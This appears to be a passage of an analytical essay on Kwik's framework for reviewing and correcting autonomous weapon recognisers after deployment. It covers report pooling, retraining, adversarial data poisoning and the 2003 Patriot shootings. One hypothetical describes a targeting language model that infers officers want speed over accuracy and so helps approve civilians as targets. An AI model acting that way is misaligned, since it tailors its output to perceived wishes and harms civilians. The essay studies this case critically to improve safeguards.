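In the clothing case, Kwik thinks a new review would probably not ban the drone, because the fault is rare. The reviewers might instead prohibit its use in regions where people commonly wear such patterns.

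Kwik is stricter about a second hypothetical example, a language model that helps officers assess targets. The model infers from hurried messages that the officers want speed more than accuracy, and as a result the officers approve many civilians as targets. Telling officers to avoid certain words would remove one trigger, but a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation. Kwik would therefore withdraw the model for extensive tests. A recogniser that misreads one garment may likewise misread others, so testers should try other garments and angles before anyone lifts the restriction.

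An approval that reviewers may later reverse fits awkwardly with Article 36, which tells states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon. Kwik admits that this tension is unlikely to disappear. He answers that reviewers judge the weapon's normal expected use at the time of the review, so they can approve a weapon they reasonably believe to be lawful and reconsider if they learn more.

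### Pooling reports from several units

Even a quick review would probably take longer than the month the operation lasted, so commanders have to notice the problem themselves. NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment phase, but Kwik writes that in practice forces mostly use it to judge whether the attack achieved its military aim or needs repeating. He wants them to use surveillance after an attack to check whether it harmed civilians, and to pass reports to neighbouring units as well as to headquarters.

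A small calculation with invented figures shows why sharing matters. Suppose the chance of a systematic fault is 1% before the operation, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of a wrongly attacked civilian is ten times likelier if the fault exists than if it does not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten:

| Independent reports | Odds of a systematic fault | Chance |
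|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

If three platoons have one report each and do not share them, each commander would put the chance of a fault at 9% and may well blame bad luck. An officer with all three reports would put it at 91%, provided the reports are independent. Three soldiers describing the same strike provide little more evidence than one.

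Platoons with nothing to report also provide evidence, but only if they looked. Suppose ten platoons fly the drone, and each has a 50% chance of producing a report if the fault exists and a 5% chance if it does not. A platoon that checked its strikes and found no error then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95. With three reports and seven platoons that checked and found nothing, the odds are

1/99 × 10³ × (0.5/0.95)⁷ ≈ 0.11

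If the seven platoons checked whom they had hit and sent no reports of errors, the chance that the drone is faulty is about 10%. If they never checked, their silence is no evidence and the chance remains 91%. A headquarters that treats missing reports as good news could therefore keep using a drone that is very probably faulty.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

A commander who learns of the pattern should respond even if their own drones have never failed, because all the drones run the same software. Kwik describes three acceptable responses. The commander can stop using the drone, order more surveillance and fly it only where there are no local civilians, or use it only to defend against attacks in places without civilians nearby.

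A fourth commander only checks that nobody in the area is wearing distinctive clothing. Kwik considers this unreasonable because the commander is guessing at the cause. The reports show that the drones misidentify local people, but only technical analysis could link the errors to a textile pattern seen from a certain angle. Until that analysis is done, he argues, commanders should assume the broadest plausible cause.

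If enemy fighters learn that the drones avoid people in local dress, they can exploit this caution by staying close to such people or dressing like them. A narrower restriction would be harder to exploit, so the deployer has a military reason as well as a humanitarian one to find the exact cause quickly.

Kwik presents the framework as a whole as best practice, although on a generous reading the law may already require it through the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Article 36 mentions nothing later than a weapon's adoption, so he offers reviews after that point as a recommendation for future law. He is firmer that once a commander has information that casts reasonable doubt on a weapon, the duty to take precautions requires action, and carrying on as before would be unreasonable.

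This position can reward commanders who do not look for risks. Kwik notes that without monitoring, nobody can objectively call inaction unreasonable, and that a commander who never learned of a risk lacks the guilty mind required for a conviction. But he also writes that the duty to prevent a recurrence begins once a risk becomes "knowable". That test is better because it also covers deployers that could easily have found out. In the clothing case, one officer could have learned of the risk by comparing a few reports.

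### From a failure to a new version

Restrictions limit the harm, but they leave the recogniser as it was. To correct it, the deployer and its developers have to work through several steps:

1. Log every input and output, including the image, label, score, model version, distance and angle.
2. Restrict use as soon as reports suggest a fault.
3. Find the cause by replaying the logged images and changing one thing at a time, such as the garment or the light, until the wrong label disappears. The deployer can then narrow the restriction.
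4. Collect and label new images. These should show the garment on different people and from many angles, and also real targets from the angle that caused the error. Otherwise the recogniser might learn that anything seen from that angle is harmless.
5. Retrain the recogniser on the old and new images together.
6. Retest it on images that the developers did not use for training, including the patterns that deceived earlier versions.
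7. Release the new version, tell the units and the legal reviewers what has changed, and keep logging.

Kwik compares the log to an airliner's flight recorder. He also mentions the argument that automatic recording makes it harder for people to slant an investigation or coordinate their accounts. Storage is not a serious obstacle, because an hour of flight at 30 images per second and 200 kilobytes per image takes up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

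Recovering the log is harder, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory. It has to transmit its images before impact, or a second drone has to film the attack. The Molniya drones had no antennas, so whoever launched them could not have received any images from them. Users may therefore have the least evidence about the weapons that operate with the least human supervision.

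There is little public evidence of such retraining in war. Brave1 gave RFE/RL no details of how Ukraine adapts to the striped trucks. Even if later versions of the software find more of these trucks, that would not show whether the software also mistakes more civilian trucks for military ones.

### How the process can fail

The process cannot start if nobody notices the error. Kwik summarises a 2024 study by Hathaway and Khan of how US forces assess their strikes afterwards. The study found that the forces devoted too few resources to collecting data, that the data were often incomplete, and that the work was slow, especially in hard-to-reach places. Most assessments concentrated on the military result and rarely accounted for harm to civilians. Kwik also cites the study's criticism that armed forces too readily describe deaths as accidents when the cause may be a recurring problem, such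 as outdated intelligence.

Missing data can also make a recogniser worse. From the air, a burning civilian van may look much like a burning military truck, so analysts may record a false positive as a success. Suppose drones hit 90 military trucks and 10 civilian vans, and analysts notice only two of the vans. If the developers add the other 98 images to the training data as "military truck", about 8% of those labels are wrong, and retraining on them reinforces the recogniser's mistakes.

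Reports can arrive too late to be useful. The British parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that inquiries into friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 took 28 months for a case in which one British tank fired on another and killed two soldiers, and 14 months for an American aircraft's attack on a British vehicle. In the tank case, the board of inquiry did not convene until the military police had finished their investigation, more than a year after the deaths. An opponent that repaints its trucks every 90 days would use nine new designs in 28 months. The deployer therefore needs a quick technical report that does not have to wait for a decision about blame.

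An opponent can plant evidence too. It might paint dummies in a particular pattern, wait until the deployer has trained its recogniser to label that pattern as a decoy, and then paint the same pattern on real trucks. It could also send false reports of civilian deaths to get the drones grounded. In the earlier calculation, three invented reports would raise the estimated chance of a fault from 1% to 91% if headquarters believed they were genuine and independent.

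A better protection than ignoring outside reports is to compare each one with the logs and other sources, and to have people check new images before they enter the training data. Outside reports can reveal real harm. In Kwik's example of the language model, a non-governmental organisation revealed the civilian deaths.

Some systems can skip that check by retraining themselves during use. Kwik notes that this can help against an opponent that keeps changing its methods, as spam filters adapt to new spam, but it also makes the system harder to predict. In a war, retraining during use would also let the opponent supply some of the training images.

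Finally, correcting one error can cause others. A neural network trained mainly on new examples may lose some of its ability to handle old ones, and an average score can hide this. Suppose testers try two versions of a recogniser on the same 1,000 images:

| Images | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the clothing pattern | 10 | 0 |
| 950 of everything else | 10 | 15 |
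| All 1,000 | 20 | 15 |

The new version makes fewer errors overall, but its errors on everything except the clothing rose from 10 to 15. The five extra errors could be due to chance, or they could all be mislabelled ambulances. Testers should therefore look at every image that the old version labelled correctly and the new one did not.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air defence system is a well-documented case of an armed force trying to learn from misclassification errors. In both of the 2003 shootings, the system's automatic classification misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

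On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found many contributing causes. The Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Tornado's identification transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about.

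In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, recounts how commanders changed the procedure after this shooting. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would take a second look before firing. Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found an American F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

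The second shooting happened under a procedure meant to prevent another mistake. Rehearsing the procedure with a simulated false missile might have revealed the problem. A deployer that restricts a recogniser in a hurry should likewise test the restriction with the people who will have to follow it.

More reports from the field might not have prevented the shootings, because the Army already had warnings. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that a series of tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and crew training did not include the information. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there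 had never been enough support to fix the problem properly. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, traced warnings about identification to tests in the early 1990s (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

An even clearer warning came in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Ding blames weak links between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. As a favourable example, he cites the 2021 airlift from Kabul, during which developers upgraded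 planning software.

In the clothing case, Kwik imagines a deployer that does not know about a fault, whereas in these failures the Army knew about several and did not correct them in time. Iterative assessment needs somebody with the authority to act on its reports, or it will only produce more reports that go unread.

The inquiries also had to work with poor records. According to the Defense Science Board, there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The British inquiry estimated that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different things, but a complete log would have let investigators check.

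After the war, the Army developed new Patriot software to address many of these problems and tested it with a trained unit. Simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The unit had not reached the intended training standard, so the test could not clearly separate software faults from poor crew preparation. Hawley's team still came under enormous pressure to support the software's release on the promise that it would be corrected later.

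Divided responsibility was part of the difficulty. The programme manager had to submit a plan for correcting any equipment fault that a test revealed, but when the fault was in the training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, not demand a plan. Recognisers could easily run into the same problem, because a false positive may call for new training images, a higher threshold or different instructions for operators. A deployer should put one official in charge of all three and release no new version without that official's approval.

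By 2017, Hawley reports, the Army had added more oversight of the decision to fire, and its training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But the training had not become much longer.

### Cost, secrecy and the risk to civilians

Kwik concedes that iterative assessment takes time, people and equipment, and that some states would lack the resources to do all of it. An aircraft that stays to see whom a strike has killed is unavailable for other tasks. Manufacturers could reduce the work by building logging into their systems.

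Forces can also investigate a random sample of strikes. If 5% of strikes hit the wrong object, 59 thorough investigations give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and a force that launches thousands of drones can manage that many. If the error rate is 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 investigations. Sampling can find common faults with few investigations, but it cannot replace following up specific complaints.

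Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, since an opponent could learn from a log of failures which patterns work. But the Patriot inquiries suggest that a force can publish useful lessons without releasing everything. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, yet its public summary names the main faults and recommends more operator control. British and American investigators shared evidence about the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, later published lessons from the case for a different air defence system that Australia was about to introduce.

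Allies that use the same recogniser need more than a summary, because their copies have the same fault. The public could receive a description of the error and the response, without the images. In the clothing case, local people would already know whom the drones had killed and what the dead were wearing, so complete secrecy might hide more from the deployer's own citizens than from the opponent.

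The moral objection is that a deployer who learns from accidents is using civilians as test subjects. Kwik's comparison with medicines is weak here. People in a drug trial agree to take part, may benefit from the drug and can leave, none of which is true of somebody walking under a drone. Kwik replies in part that his framework adds to existing duties rather than replacing them. He assumes the deployer has already tested the weapon properly, so he is not defending the use of a system nobody has tried to understand.

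Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places much less weight on learning after deployment. It treats vulnerability to opponents as a design problem and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract.

Patriot partly supports this view. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for nuclear war, and gave operators few opportunities to intervene. No commander could redesign that mode during a campaign. But commanders can quickly change where and when they use a weapon. Extensive testing had also failed to find the fault in the clothing case, so certification would probably not have found it either.

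The deployer can reduce the risk to civilians by expanding use in stages. It could first limit the drone's search to closed military areas and check every detection. After 300 independent detections without a false positive, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of detections under those conditions are wrong. It would then decide whether that error rate is low enough for a road with some civilian traffic. It should also decide in advance when to stop, such as after two independent reports of the same kind of error. But an opponent may save its best pattern until the drone reaches busier roads, so each new stage needs its own adversarial test.
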